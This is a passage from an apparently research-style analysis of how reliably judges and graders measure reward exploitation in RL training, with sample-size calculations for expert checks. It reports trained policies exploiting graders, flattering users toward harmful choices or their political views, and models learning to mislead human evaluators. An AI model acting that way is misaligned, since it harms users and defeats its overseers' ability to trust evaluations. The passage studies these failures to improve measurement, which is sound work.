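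The exploitation rate requires unanimity in the opposite direction, counting a credit as a grader error only when all three panel members reject it. If each member independently catches 95% of wrong credits, the panel catches about 86%. The rate therefore misses some real errors, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues call it a lower bound. That description assumes that the members rarely all reject a valid credit, because the rate would count their shared mistake as an error by the grader.

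A judge related to the training grader can bias the estimate differently. If the two were built from similar data, they may accept the same empty phrases, and comparing them won't reveal those errors. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Doubao-lite, a relative of the training grader, measured a much smaller loss of appropriateness than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a larger gain in coverage (17.7 points versus 5.5). These differences are consistent with a related judge making training look better than it was. But Doubao-lite was also more lenient with the untrained model, so general leniency could explain them too. Separating the two explanations would require an equally lenient judge from another family.

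DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the gold judge in ProRubric, also wrote the grouped criteria used in training, so it might have favored policies trained on its own wording. When Doubao-lite wrote the groups instead, appropriateness changed by less than 2 points in the one policy trained on them, which suggests that this bias was small.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, both training graders and one panel member, GPT-5.4, are OpenAI models. Under the exploitation rule, a wrong credit does not count as exploitation if even one panel member also gives it. Before training, however, GPT-5.4 was the least likely of the three members to credit a criterion that the other two rejected.

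### A blind rating of trained policies

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* comes closer to the missing check. Its three authors rated 150 responses from trained policies, 50 in each of three settings, without knowing which training step each response came from. Simulated users rewarded the policies, and some of these users wanted encouragement for a harmful choice, such as starting to smoke to lose weight, or agreement with their political views. A separate judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored how far each response exploited these wishes.

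The judge agreed with the authors almost as much as they agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.786 versus 0.807. Its rank correlation with them was slightly higher than theirs with one another, at 0.831 versus 0.822.

This is good evidence that the judge can tell more harmful responses from less harmful ones in these settings, even after reinforcement learning has changed the text. However, the researchers made the task easier by choosing responses with a wide range of judge scores. On the five-point scale, a 1 is easier to tell from a 5 than a 2 is from a 3, and getting the easier cases right raises both measures.

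The pooled ratings can't show whether agreement changes during training, but one result is a reason to check. The judge rated responses as less harmful than the authors did in the two advice settings, but the paper reports no such difference for the political one. The judge's bias therefore seems to depend on the kind of response, which also changes during training. The researchers could look for a trend by comparing the judge's and raters' scores separately for early and late steps, although 150 responses would reveal only a large one.

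The ratings also provide little evidence about rubric graders. The raters had written the study themselves and judged harm on a general scale, whereas a medical rubric needs a clinician to judge many separate points. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that supplied the reward, only with another language model, and the two agreed poorly.

### The size of a direct test

Researchers could test the gold judgments directly by having experts apply the rubric to responses from several checkpoints of one run, without telling them which checkpoint each response came from. They could then compare both the grader and the gold judge with the same expert verdicts.

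Suppose agreement with the experts falls from *p*₁ = 80% at an early checkpoint to *p*₂ = 70% at a late one. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of independent verdicts needed at each checkpoint is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 290$$

A fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

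Verdicts on the same response aren't independent, because a confusing answer can make the judge and the expert disagree on many criteria at once. If experts judge *k* criteria per response and agreement on any two of them has correlation *r*, the required number of verdicts grows by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. The table uses an invented correlation of 0.2.

| Criteria judged per response | Verdicts per checkpoint | Responses per checkpoint |
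|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 5 | 522 | 105 |
| 12 | 928 | 78 |
| 26 | 1,740 | 67 |

Going from 12 criteria to 26 nearly doubles the number of verdicts but reduces the number of responses needed by only 11, so experts would do better to judge more responses on only some of a long rubric's criteria. Using the same prompts and criteria at every checkpoint also helps. If agreement on a criterion early in training correlates at 0.3 with agreement on it later, the basic requirement falls from 290 to about 200.

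Agreement rates alone can't show whether a gold judge's errors have distorted the trend in gold scores. For example, a judge might wrongly fail 10 of every 100 criteria and wrongly pass 10 others early in training, then wrongly fail 20 and wrongly pass none late in training. Its agreement with experts is 80% both times, but the gold pass rate falls by 20 points even if the answers are equally good. Researchers would need to report the two kinds of error separately at each checkpoint.

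They would also need two experts per response, to find out whether responses from late in training are harder for anyone to judge. Text that training has optimized can fool even experts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training a model on human feedback made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. Experts would therefore need enough time and reference material to check what they read.

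With 12 criteria per response, three checkpoints and two experts, the test would take about 5,600 labels. Mahmoud and colleagues used about 6,400 expert labels to check their panel on GPT-4's responses.
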